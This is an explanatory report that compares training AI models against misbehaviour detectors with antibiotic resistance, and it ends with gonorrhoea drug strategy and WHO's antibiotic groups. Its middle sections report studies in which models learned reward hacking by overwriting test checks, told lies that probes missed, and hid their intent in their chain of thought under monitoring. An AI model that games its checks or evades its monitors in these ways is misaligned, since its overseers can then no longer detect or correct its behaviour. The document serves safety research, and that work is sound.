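With growth rates in place of rewards and hours in place of rounds, the formula describes an infection. A strain that starts with N(0) cells and grows at rate g per hour has N(0) × e^(gt) cells after t hours, and its share is that number divided by the total. An antibiotic lowers the growth rate of susceptible cells, often below zero, and leaves that of resistant cells nearly unchanged. If R is the ratio of resistant to susceptible cells, and the two growth rates are g₁ and g₂, then

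R(t) = R(0) × e^((g₁ − g₂)t).

How fast the ratio of missed to caught cheating grows depends only on the gap between their rates. In the example, the rate for missed cheating is higher by 0.6 a round, so the ratio goes from 1 to 499 at the start to about 30 to 1 after 16 rounds. Starting from the same ratio, a resistant strain whose growth rate is higher by 0.6 an hour would make the same shift in 16 hours.

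The previous section's formula for resistance that fades once a hospital stops using a drug is the same equation with g₁ slightly below g₂. If the developer takes the detector out of the reward, however, caught cheating is no longer penalized, so both kinds of cheating earn 1.0 and the gap between them is zero. The damage stops growing, but missed cheating keeps whatever lead it has, as resistance does when it doesn't put the bacteria at a disadvantage.

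Honest work corresponds most closely to the harmless bacteria that compete with both the susceptible and the resistant strain for space and food, so an infection with only those two strains has no counterpart to it. When a doctor kills the harmless bacteria along with the susceptible strain, the resistant strain faces less competition. Similarly, a training penalty that often falls on honest work by mistake lowers the reward for that work and gives undetected cheating an advantage.

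### Over-optimisation curves

In the table, the average reward rises from start to finish, while honest work rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured curves of this shape in language models. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

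For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α describes how much the optimisation gains early on, and β describes how fast the proxy's flaws eat into the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start.

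Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The curve for this method was R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose this form using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on more comparisons also did better, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect, since a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

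They also calculated the effect of replacing the proxy with a newly trained one k times during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, this raises the gold score at distance d by βd log k, so fresh tools help, but each replacement adds less than the one before.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train no separate reward model. A developer therefore cannot avoid over-optimisation just by dropping the reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula itself may not be special.

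Aouad and colleagues asked how much the size of the proxy's training set matters. In their theory, the largest gain in gold score that a developer can achieve grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the fit was close. On this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. Improving a measurement tool with more data would then buy surprisingly little extra room for training on it. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model, however, and did not train one.

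These curves describe overall answer quality, and α and β have to be measured on the system in question, so the curves don't predict when a lie detector will fail. Gao and colleagues also expected the curves to stop holding once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 could not do.

### Whether missed cheating pays

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the most direct test of the three-behaviour example in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of 65,000 exchanges, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to a user's question. They trained a probe as a lie detector on 5 per cent of the dataset and used it to help label the rest, simulating raters who like a convincing lie but reject one the detector flags. An undetected lie scored +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained Llama models, mainly one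 with 8 billion parameters, on the resulting preferences.

With reinforcement learning, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the share of lies the detector caught. The model lied in over 85 per cent of its answers when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies, compared with 8 per cent of its answers when the detector caught 95 per cent.

The rewards alone would put that threshold much lower. If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would earn 2 − 3c on average, where c is the share of lies caught. The truth earns 1, so lying would earn less than the truth once the detector caught more than a third of lies. The models kept lying at far higher catch rates, which suggests that they had learned to tell lies this detector tends to miss. Consistent with this, Cundy and Gleave found that the deceptive models' answers got past the detector used in training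 almost every time.

The pattern of a detector's errors can matter more than their number. If the errors are random, every attempt to cheat carries the same risk of being caught, and the developer can deter cheating by raising the penalty. But a larger penalty won't deter a kind of cheating that the detector reliably misses, because the model is never penalized for it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this idea by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that checked its code. Some runs penalised the model whenever a probe or a second language model, acting as judge, flagged a hack. Others used a simulated monitor that gave the right answer except in a random 10 or 30 per cent of cases. Over ten runs of each kind, most of those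 with an ordinary probe or judge ended in reward hacking. The simulated monitors did as well or better, even compared with probes and judges that had been more accurate before training.

Their figures show why a monitor with random errors can succeed. The reward was 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran. With a simulated monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, they put the expected reward for hacking at 0.8, which is the result if a penalty cancels the 3.0 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5). An honest attempt earned about 1.25, although only about 35 per cent of honest attempts solved the problem at the stage when hacking usually began. Hacking therefore earned less on average than honest attempts, and because the monitor's errors were random, the model had no way to hack that was less likely to be caught.

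An earlier benchmark, *Steering RL Training* (2025), had seemed to favour probes. It used the same model and nearly the same loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of attempts, close to the 0.1 per cent in the example. When trained without a monitor, it found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run and then hacked 79 per cent of the time. The table shows the results when the developers either deducted reward for flagged attempts or screened them out so that those attempts had no direct effect on the model's weights.

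| Monitor | Accuracy | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Random errors | 90% | 15% hacking on average, 1 of 3 runs hacked | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% during penalty training | 0% hacking | 1 run hacked |
| Language-model judge | About 50% during training | Still protective, but coding suffered | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

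In *Steering RL Training*, a probe that was right 80 per cent of the time beat a monitor with random errors that was right 90 per cent of the time. Wong and colleagues later found the reverse. Part of the difference may be luck, because *Steering RL Training* had only three runs of each kind. If half of all runs go wrong, three in a row will still go right one time in eight. The runs were also shorter, at 200 steps compared with 400 in the later coding experiments.

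The probes also differed in their training data. The benchmark's probe was trained on hacks of the same loophole it was used to detect, while the ordinary probe in the later work was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own coding problems, it also suppressed hacking. A probe made for one known kind of cheating has fewer gaps for a model to find, but a developer can build it only after seeing that cheating.

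In one case from the benchmark, a monitor caught most hacks, but training still reinforced hacking because the few that slipped through earned enough to keep the average reward for hacks above the overall average. In runs that ended in hacking, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over training, while they lost little or none in the other runs. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish that the model had adapted to the monitor.

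### Whether the model can reach it

Cheating that would earn a reward does no harm if the model never tries it. Cundy and Gleave compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it gives direct feedback on which lies work. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model never tries anything out during training. DPO-trained models lied in less than 25 per cent of answers when the lie detector caught lies at realistic rates, and the figure rose gradually as the detector got worse.

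DPO gave the models the same incentive to lie and the same labels as reinforcement learning did, but no way to search for lies that the detector missed. This makes DPO safer in this setting, though reinforcement learning usually produces more capable models.

The strength of the KL penalty mattered too. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, a weak penalty produced undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, and a strong one brought lying down towards zero. With a detector that caught 91 per cent, the penalty made much less difference. This fits the worked example, because a stronger penalty amounts to fewer rounds, and the number of rounds matters most when there is missed cheating to amplify. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models uses weaker and weaker ones.

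OpenAI's 2025 finding fits the same pattern. A model penalised for "bad thoughts" hid its intent and mostly kept cheating. The penalty applied to the stated plan, while cheating that passed the tests was still rewarded. Cheating without stating a plan therefore earned a high reward, and it was easy to reach from the model's starting behaviour.

The effect of scale is unclear. Cundy and Gleave found no consistent trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses, but detectors that read activations also become more accurate as models grow. When they used a more accurate reward model in reinforcement learning, the trained models lied more at any given catch rate. Better feedback helps a model learn the behaviour that earns the most reward, which in this experiment was lying without being detected.

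### When honest work is easier to learn

Most of these experiments use a task at which honest work often fails. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor. In the example, easier problems raise the reward for honest work above 0.6 and reduce the advantage of undetected cheating. They may also let the model become good at honest solutions before it finds the loophole.

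*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a training setup in which the model could easily earn reward honestly. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B model to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations. One set of probes marked each factual claim in the model's text and estimated whether it was false. When a claim looked doubtful, the model could keep, withdraw or correct it. A second set of probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and those scores went into the reward.

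The model could always earn reward honestly, either by supplying the right fact if it knew it or by admitting the mistake if it did not. In the coding experiments, by contrast, a model that could not solve the problem had no honest way to earn the main reward.

The training also included two safeguards. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its own activations. The developers also multiplied the probe's score by ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic, so strange text that scored high on the probe would still get a low reward.

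Hallucination fell by 58 per cent, but this figure describes the trained model with the monitoring probes running and the reward probes choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections. The training itself accounts for a small part of it:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its text more accurate.
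- 13 came from corrections that resolved a false claim.

Attaching the monitoring system to the untrained model, with corrections inserted as it wrote, already reduced hallucination by roughly 30 per cent. The 10 points that the model achieved alone seem to be a real improvement, because it made almost exactly as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, and so had not simply become vaguer. However, Google's Gemini model, with web search, both supplied the labels for training the probes and graded the final results. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand, but a false claim that Gemini tends to accept could still have gone undetected by both the probes and the evaluation.

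The probes reportedly still worked after training. On the trained model's own activations, 85 per cent of the monitoring system's alarms were correct, and it caught 56 per cent of false claims. Nobody had trained the model for or against the monitoring probes, so this is evidence that one set of probes can stay useful while another supplies the reward. The reward probes are a harder test, because the model had been trained on their scores. Using them to select corrections worked equally well with the trained model's activations and the frozen model's, though this comparison comes from a single run.

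Using a frozen copy is not enough by itself. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also read only the original model's activations, yet their models learned to write lies that it missed. The difference is more likely due to the task, because correcting or withdrawing a claim was easier to learn than fooling the probe. Prasad and colleagues give the same explanation, but add that it may not hold with more training.

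### Damage to a probe on a well-behaved model

A model can behave well after training even if the detector no longer works on it. Wong and colleagues tested for this damage by comparing a probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. If the scores have dropped, training has changed the activations in a way that makes the probe less likely to flag hacking.

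With ordinary probes, the damage came in two stages. The model first adopted hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common, and by then the average score had dropped by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The probe trained on the environment's own hacks gave a less expected result. Its training examples came from three earlier runs. When Wong and colleagues repeated those runs with the probe in the reward, hacking never took hold and the probe's scores did not drift. In seven new runs, which presented the problems in a different order, the probe also suppressed hacking, but its scores fell by 0.32, at least as much as those of the ordinary probes.

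In those seven runs the penalty suppressed the hacking, so a developer looking only at behaviour would have had no reason to doubt the probe. But the probe had become less reliable for examining that model, and would have been less likely to detect the hacking if later training had brought it back.

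## Deciding whether to train on a tool or hold it back

Training models against the probe that Wong and colleagues built from their own coding problems stopped the models from hacking, but it also made the probe less useful for examining them. A developer might accept that trade-off if behaviour improved enough and other tools remained to check it. Researchers disagree about how often both conditions will hold, and their proposals range from a flat ban on such training to making a model's internals part of the training method.

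### Never training on the tools that look inside

Zvi would let developers train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on techniques for analysing that method, including probes and chain-of-thought monitors. He argues that training on these techniques would leave developers unable to see what the model is doing where they most need to.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in a 2022 passage that Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He doesn't estimate in the passage how large each effect is. A ban on such training can be justified without that estimate if hidden misalignment is bad enough and no other tool would find it,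 but critics dispute the second condition.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that the ban draws its line in the right place. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all alignment training pushes a model towards some measurable stand-in for good behaviour, such as a rating of its final output. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the line for the opposite reason. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 survey of the debate, he thinks even training on ratings of outputs does harm, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves the remaining problems harder to find.

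In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen defended keeping activations out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for problems upstream, first in the chain of thought and then in the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and then sees nothing wrong in them, the model may just have activations that are harder to read, and the developer has nothing further upstream to check.

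Nanda replied that "internals" covers many things. If training makes linear probes unreliable, which detect a concept along one direction in the activations, non-linear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He acknowledged that all of these might be fragile. The Goodfire experiment on hallucinations partly supports his reply, since one set of probes still worked after the developers had used another set in the reward. However, the model could easily earn reward honestly on that task.

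The ban also protects a tool only from failures caused by training on it. Some of Zvi's readers argued that a capable model could leave its plans out of the chain of thought even if training never pushed it to. One doubted this, arguing that the model thinks by writing the text, and others answered that models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. A developer who has never trained on a tool therefore still has to test whether it works.

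### Training on some measures and keeping others

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, would not train on the measure he relies on to check a model, or on anything remotely similar to it. Under this rule, developers could train on any type of measure, including one based on the model's internals, as long as they keep a sufficiently different one for validation.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that a good score on a measure used in training carries little information, but a second measure still helps if it catches most of the misbehaviour that the first one misses. For example, a developer can train against a frozen probe, then build a new probe on the finished model for the evaluation. The more the two probes make the same mistakes, the less the second one helps.

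Supporters of this view attach other conditions too, most of which follow from the training experiments. Honest behaviour has to be within the model's reach. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has to be strong, and so does the penalty for getting caught. The survey cites a study called *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which models trained against deception probes learned to be honest when both penalties were high enough. (As in the three-behaviour example, a heavy penalty has a lasting effect only on cheating that runs some risk of being caught.)

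Steven Byrnes raises a problem for any plan that relies on repeated alignment training with a fixed judge. If the optimisation is strong, the model will learn to satisfy the judge without behaving well. If it is weak, it may not be enough to correct a model that keeps drifting as it learns new things. The survey responds that several strong and varied measures might keep the model in a stable cycle, with regular training correcting each small drift. There is little evidence for this so far, and the survey expresses only moderate optimism.

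A developer can also use a detection without penalising the model. The survey suggests asking a language model to describe the misbehaviour in general terms, deriving a principle that would rule it out, and teaching the model being trained to reason with that principle. This gives the model less direct feedback on what the detector misses. The survey supports training against careless work and reward hacking more than training against scheming, which is deliberate deception in pursuit of the model's own goals. A developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

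### Finding out by experiment

Nanda does not claim that developers of the largest models should train on internals. He thinks researchers should find out what happens when they do, and he separates four practices that the ban lumps together:

1. Developers add a probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate through the probe. The training algorithm can then compute exactly which changes to the activations would lower the score.
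2. Developers add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning. The algorithm then has only a number for each attempt, with no direct information about how the probe produced it.
3. Developers alter the activations during training, for instance by removing the direction that represents an unwanted concept.
4. Developers do any of these and also retrain the tool at regular intervals.

Training on a tool is attractive because some goals may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals. Rating a good answer cannot establish whether the model gave it for the right reasons or only because it had recognised that someone was watching, but a probe might.

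Nanda argues that this could work because training tends to take the path of least resistance. The probe has to withstand everything the training can do if getting around it is the only way for the model to do the task well. Otherwise, it only has to be harder to get around than another good way of doing the task is to learn. He reports that removing concepts during fine-tuning seemed to work to some extent on this principle.

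He worries most about the fourth practice. A developer who trains against one frozen probe can probably build another afterwards. But if the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, each new version penalises whatever representation the model has moved to, so training pushes the model away from being readable by probes at all. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing a reward model during training raises the true score that training can reach, so a developer may want to replace it often to get better results. Nanda expects retraining probes to bring the same benefit, and considers this unfortunate.

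One commenter questioned this, suggesting that a model that has changed its representations once in a way a new linear probe can still read might keep changing them in readable ways. The second refresh would then be no riskier than the first. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing would eventually break probing, but neither of them had data.

Nanda finds the second practice less worrying because no gradient passes through the probe, but commenters disagreed here too. One guessed that differentiating through a probe would break only that probe, while reinforcement learning would teach the model habits that get past other probes too. The question matters because rewards are the easiest way to use a probe in training a large model. Nanda expected the engineering work to delay adoption, but a commenter estimated that it would take a few days, and he conceded that the version using rewards would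 be only "fairly annoying". The discussion also raised reward models as a partial precedent. Developers have trained on them for years, and a reward model is typically a language model with something very like a probe attached to its last layer. But a reward model usually reads its own activations, so this history is weak evidence about what happens to the activations of the model being trained.

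Schoen's deeper objection is about the burden of proof. He thinks companies should have to show that a technique doesn't teach models to hide misbehaviour, but he expects them to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it does. As examples, he says that Anthropic originally optimised the chain of thought, and that OpenAI still uses a method that trains on it without having shown that the method avoids this problem. If he is right about how companies will behave, research into training on internals is dangerous even when the researchers are careful, because a company may adopt the method without the checks.

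Nanda thinks outsiders could easily run the missing checks, and he would probably assign one to a junior researcher. He adds that to persuade a company, critics would have to find hidden misbehaviour and also show either that the method had failed at its purpose or that the tool it broke was worth having. Critics of training on the chain of thought had an easier argument to win, because the chain of thought is clearly useful and easy to read. In early 2026 Nanda knew of no lie detector that he trusted, and he described Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release reports as experimental. If he is right, a ban on training with internals protects a test that does not work yet. But training on a weak tool may also spoil the stronger one that researchers would have built from it, so the tools' current weakness is not a sufficient reason to train on them.

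### Using internals to design the training

Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination experiment, hopes to go further and build training around interpretability, an approach it calls intentional design. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares this to steering a bus once every few hours by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The company wants to see what a model would learn from each example and choose how much of that the model keeps.

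Goodfire gives the example of a text that works through mathematics in pirate slang. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the proposed change to the model into parts with readable labels, so that a developer could accept the mathematics and refuse the slang. Deleting the pirate part from each update does not work for long, because training on the same data still reinforces pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says it has found other ways to modify the flow of gradients, the quantities that determine each update, and that models have not learned to get around them in its experiments so far. It groups these techniques under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients).

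Goodfire acknowledges that using interpretability in training could compromise it as an independent check, and proposes to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training and testing suit different tools anyway. A tool used in training has to use little compute, because it runs on every example. A thorough test needs to run only once before release, so it can use slow methods such as activation oracles, or AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length.

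This is close to Kokotajlo's rule and has the same weakness. Goodfire notes that the most successful interpretability methods so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different two sets of tools can be. It also calls all its solutions hypothetical and wants them tested extensively before anyone uses them near the training of a leading model.

Some critics accept the research but object to commercializing it. A commenter on Nanda's post feared that Goodfire would sell the technique to leading AI companies, which would then lose their held-out test. Nanda thought this was unlikely to be the company's plan, since there are only about five possible customers and each could reproduce the work itself. The commenter was still unsure how else investors expected to make their money back.

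*Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* turns the dispute into a test that a developer could apply to a particular case. It advises critics to first ask developers who train on a probe why they expect the features it relies on to withstand optimisation better than the misbehaviour does. It predicts that such developers will rarely have an answer.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer's methods produce a misaligned model one time in five. A detector catches 90 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. If the developer keeps the detector out of training, 1,000 models would divide like this:

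| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Misaligned | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All models | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The developer discards the flagged models, 22 per cent of the total. Of the 780 that pass, 20 are misaligned, so a model that passes has a 2.6 per cent chance of being misaligned.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* puts the calculation in terms of odds, which makes the two options easier to compare:

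odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) ÷ P(pass if misaligned).

With a held-back detector, the odds that a model is aligned are 4 to 1 before the test, and a pass multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, to give 38 to 1. Now suppose the developer trains on the detector and every model then passes. A pass no longer changes the odds, so to match that, training itself would have to raise them to 38 to 1. It would have to reduce the number of misaligned models from 200 in 1,000 to about 26, correcting about 87 per cent of them.

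The break-even cure rate has a simple form. If m is the share of misaligned models that a held-back detector misses, and P is the share of all models that pass it, training has to cure

1 − m ÷ P

of misaligned models to do as well. Here that is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.78. A detector that keeps some of its power after training lowers the bar. If it still catches half of the remaining misaligned models, with the same rate of false alarms, a cure rate of 76 per cent is enough.

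Training experiments have produced results on both sides of a threshold like this one. Cundy and Gleave's models became mostly honest when trained with a very good lie detector and mostly dishonest when trained with a mediocre one. The developer in the example could not use the detector to tell which had happened, because every model passes it whether honest or dishonest. A developer who trains on the detector therefore needs a second tool to check the cure rate.

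The example adapts one in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, where misalignment is more common. In that version, 90 per cent of models are misaligned, and the test gives the right result for 90 per cent of aligned models and 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Half the models that pass a held-back test are aligned, compared with 10 per cent if the developer trains on the test and the training cures nothing. The break-even cure rate is only 44 per cent. Training looks more competitive when misalignment is common, though mainly because so many of the models that pass a held-back test are still misaligned. The post concedes that if one model in 100 were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass, a held-back test would raise the chance of alignment to only 2 per cent. Several independent detectors used together would do better.

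*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the assumption that training on an alignment test does nothing to fix misalignment. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a pass, and the values it learns then may persist as it becomes more capable. Training on the test at that stage could make the finished model more likely to be aligned, even though the finished model could fake a pass.

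Selecting models by a test can also make the result worse. Suppose the test rewards a model for confessing few mistakes. A dishonest model could score perfectly by admitting nothing, while an honest model with some small faults would score badly. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, the multiplier drops below 1, and the developer would do better to release the first model it trains than to select by the test.

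### When discarding models is too expensive

The 2.6 per cent figure assumes that the developer can keep making models until one passes. On average this takes only 1.3 attempts, but a developer may not be able to afford a second one. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives a hypothetical example in which each training run costs 10 billion dollars.

In the next table, the developer releases the first model that passes. If the budget runs out before any model passes, the developer releases the last one, even though the detector has flagged it. The right-hand column gives the cure rate at which training on the detector does equally well.

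| Models the developer can afford | Chance of releasing a misaligned model | Break-even cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 68% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% |
| No limit | 2.6% | 87% |

If a developer has the budget to train only one model, holding the detector back does nothing to reduce the risk, and training on it is better if doing so ever corrects a misaligned model. This is a strong argument for training on the detector at a company that has already decided to release whatever it makes. Being able to train a second model makes a large difference, so a developer who wants a held-back detector to be useful should budget for a second attempt before training starts.

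The detector's warning could be useful even with a single model, if the developer is willing to act on it. A flagged model in this example has an 82 per cent chance of being misaligned. The developer could give it fewer permissions, restrict who can use it or return to an earlier copy. Each of these may cost less than a new training run.

### When new models share the same fault

So far each new model has had its own one-in-five chance of misalignment. But in practice a developer who discards a model will often make the next one in nearly the same way. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that the recipe produces only misaligned models, and that otherwise it produces only aligned ones.

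A model that passes on the first attempt has a 2.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the detector flags the first model, the recipe is probably faulty, and a second model from the same recipe that passes has a 32 per cent chance of being misaligned. A developer who kept retraining until a model passed would release a misaligned model 20 per cent of the time, the same as with no detector, because a faulty recipe eventually produces a pass, on average at the tenth attempt. The retraining figures assume that the detector's errors vary from one model to the next. If the recipe's fault causes the same detector error every time, further attempts provide no information.

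One reader of *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* objected more broadly that most ideas for achieving alignment will work if alignment is easy, and almost none will if it is hard. The reply was that testing helps whenever some ideas work and others do not, and that a few will probably fail even if alignment is easy. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that each failure should also lower a developer's confidence in the untested ideas, because the same community came up with all of them, often from the same assumptions.

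A flag is then a reason to change the recipe. The same post recommends using a good measure on cheap, disposable models to learn which training methods to abandon, and argues that this is better than waiting for a final model to pass by luck. A developer with no other recipe must either stop or train on the detector. Training on the detector would change the recipe rather than rerun it, and it might work, but the developer would need a second held-back tool to find out.

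### Introducing a new gonorrhoea drug

Doctors face a related decision when a new antibiotic becomes available while the old one still works. They can save the new drug until resistance to the old one spreads, or start using it immediately. The decision is urgent for gonorrhoea, because ceftriaxone is the only treatment still recommended in the United States.

Reichert, Yaesoubi and colleagues (2023), in *Resistance-minimising strategies for introducing a novel antibiotic for gonorrhoea treatment*, used a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups, such as uninfected people and people carrying a particular strain, and calculates how many move between them over time. The population represented men who have sex with men in the United States. In slides about the study, its co-author Yonatan Grad (2024) lists the four strategies that it compared:

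- Doctors hold the new drug in reserve until resistance to the current one reaches a set level.
- Doctors use either drug from the start.
- Doctors introduce the new drug gradually.
- Doctors give every patient both drugs together.

In Reichert and colleagues' model, holding a new gonorrhoea drug in reserve did not keep treatment effective longest, and they favoured introducing new drugs rapidly. They noted that cost, safety and other practical matters also count, and that better estimates of the model's key parameters could change this conclusion.

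A much cruder calculation suggests one reason why saving a drug can backfire. Suppose a resistant strain gains 10 per cent a month on the susceptible strain if every patient takes the drug, and loses 2 per cent a month because resistance slows its growth. Mutations keep resistance to an unused drug at one infection in 10,000, and doctors stop using a drug when 5 per cent of infections resist it. A drug that everyone takes then lasts about 6.5 years, so two drugs used one after the other last about 13. If half the patients take each drug from the start, each resistant strain gains only 5 per cent a month but still loses the full 2 per cent, so both drugs last about 17 years.

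The split has an advantage only because resistance makes the bacteria less fit. Without that effect, the two plans tie at about ten and a half years. The calculation also omits two points against the split. Under the other plan, the first drug would recover some of its effectiveness while doctors were using the second. A split also exposes bacteria to both drugs over the same period, which may help a strain that resists both to emerge.

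Since that study, two new drugs, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, have succeeded in trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved both for gonorrhoea in December 2025. Approval lets doctors prescribe the drugs but does not settle whether to use them first or hold them in reserve. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New gonorrhea treatments could help fight antibiotic resistance* reports that experts expect a debate about this, and that two modelling studies co-authored by Grad suggest that waiting for many treatment failures may not be the best plan. *Comparing Strategies to Introduce Two New Antibiotics for Gonorrhea* (Kline, Oliveira Roster and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to compare dividing patients equally among ceftriaxone and the two new drugs with using the drugs in sequence.

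The practical advice is more tentative than the models. Pascual, Au and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for the optimal introduction of novel antibiotics to treat uncomplicated gonorrhoea*, wanted a plan for introducing zoliflodacin that would preserve stewardship. In a poster of the recommendations, Pascual (2024) judged that there was too little evidence to decide when to introduce a new drug. He also pointed out that no experiment had established that 5 per cent resistance, the usual trigger for changing treatment guidelines, is the right level. The best plan may also depend on how common ceftriaxone resistance is locally. *Local Prevalence of Ceftriaxone Resistance Informs Optimal Deployment of New Gonorrhea Treatments* (July 2026) reached this conclusion after simulating eight ways of introducing a new drug, including some that gave it to only a fifth of patients.

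Part of this carries over to AI. A developer who has already decided to train on some tools may do better to use several at once than to use them up one by one, since a model then has to satisfy them all. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to get past either of two monitors alone but not both at once. However, the benefit would have a different source from the one in the crude calculation, because resistance often makes bacteria less fit, while undetected cheating in the three-behaviour example brings no such disadvantage.

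The gonorrhoea result is a poor guide to whether a developer should train on the last good tool. Doctors who introduce a new antibiotic early can watch for resistance with laboratory tests, which stay accurate however many patients take the drug. A developer who trains on every detector has no such independent test to check whether the detectors still work.

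## Choosing which tools to hold back

In 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide how sparingly doctors should use gepotidacin, one of the two new drugs for gonorrhoea. It put the drug in the middle of three groups, which is for antibiotics that doctors should use with some care but need not save for emergencies. An AI developer with several tools for detecting misbehaviour must make a similar decision about each tool.

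### Access, Watch and Reserve

WHO calls its three groups Access, Watch and Reserve, and calls the scheme AWaRe. The table follows the descriptions in *Antibiotic prescription patterns and determinants for influenza-like illness in selected tertiary hospitals*, a study from Bangladesh that used the scheme to analyse prescriptions.

| Group | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Active against a wide range of bacteria, with a lower potential for resistance | Amoxicillin, gentamicin |
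| Watch | Higher potential for resistance; a first or second choice for only a limited number of conditions | Ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin |
| Reserve | A last resort against bacteria that resist many drugs | Colistin, linezolid |

*WHO definitions for reserve antibiotics* (Zanichelli, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2025) counts 268 antibiotics in the scheme, 30 of them in Reserve. Ten of those 30 are also on WHO's model list of essential medicines, which countries use when deciding what their health systems should provide. In 2024 all United Nations member states agreed that Access drugs should make up 70 per cent of human antibiotic use by 2030.

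An expert committee updates the groups every two years, according to WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025). Apart from its change involving gepotidacin, the committee also put a new combination, aztreonam-avibactam, in the Reserve group in 2025.

The committee classifies individual drugs rather than chemical families. Cephalosporins appear in all three groups, with cefradine in Access, ceftriaxone in Watch and cefiderocol in Reserve.

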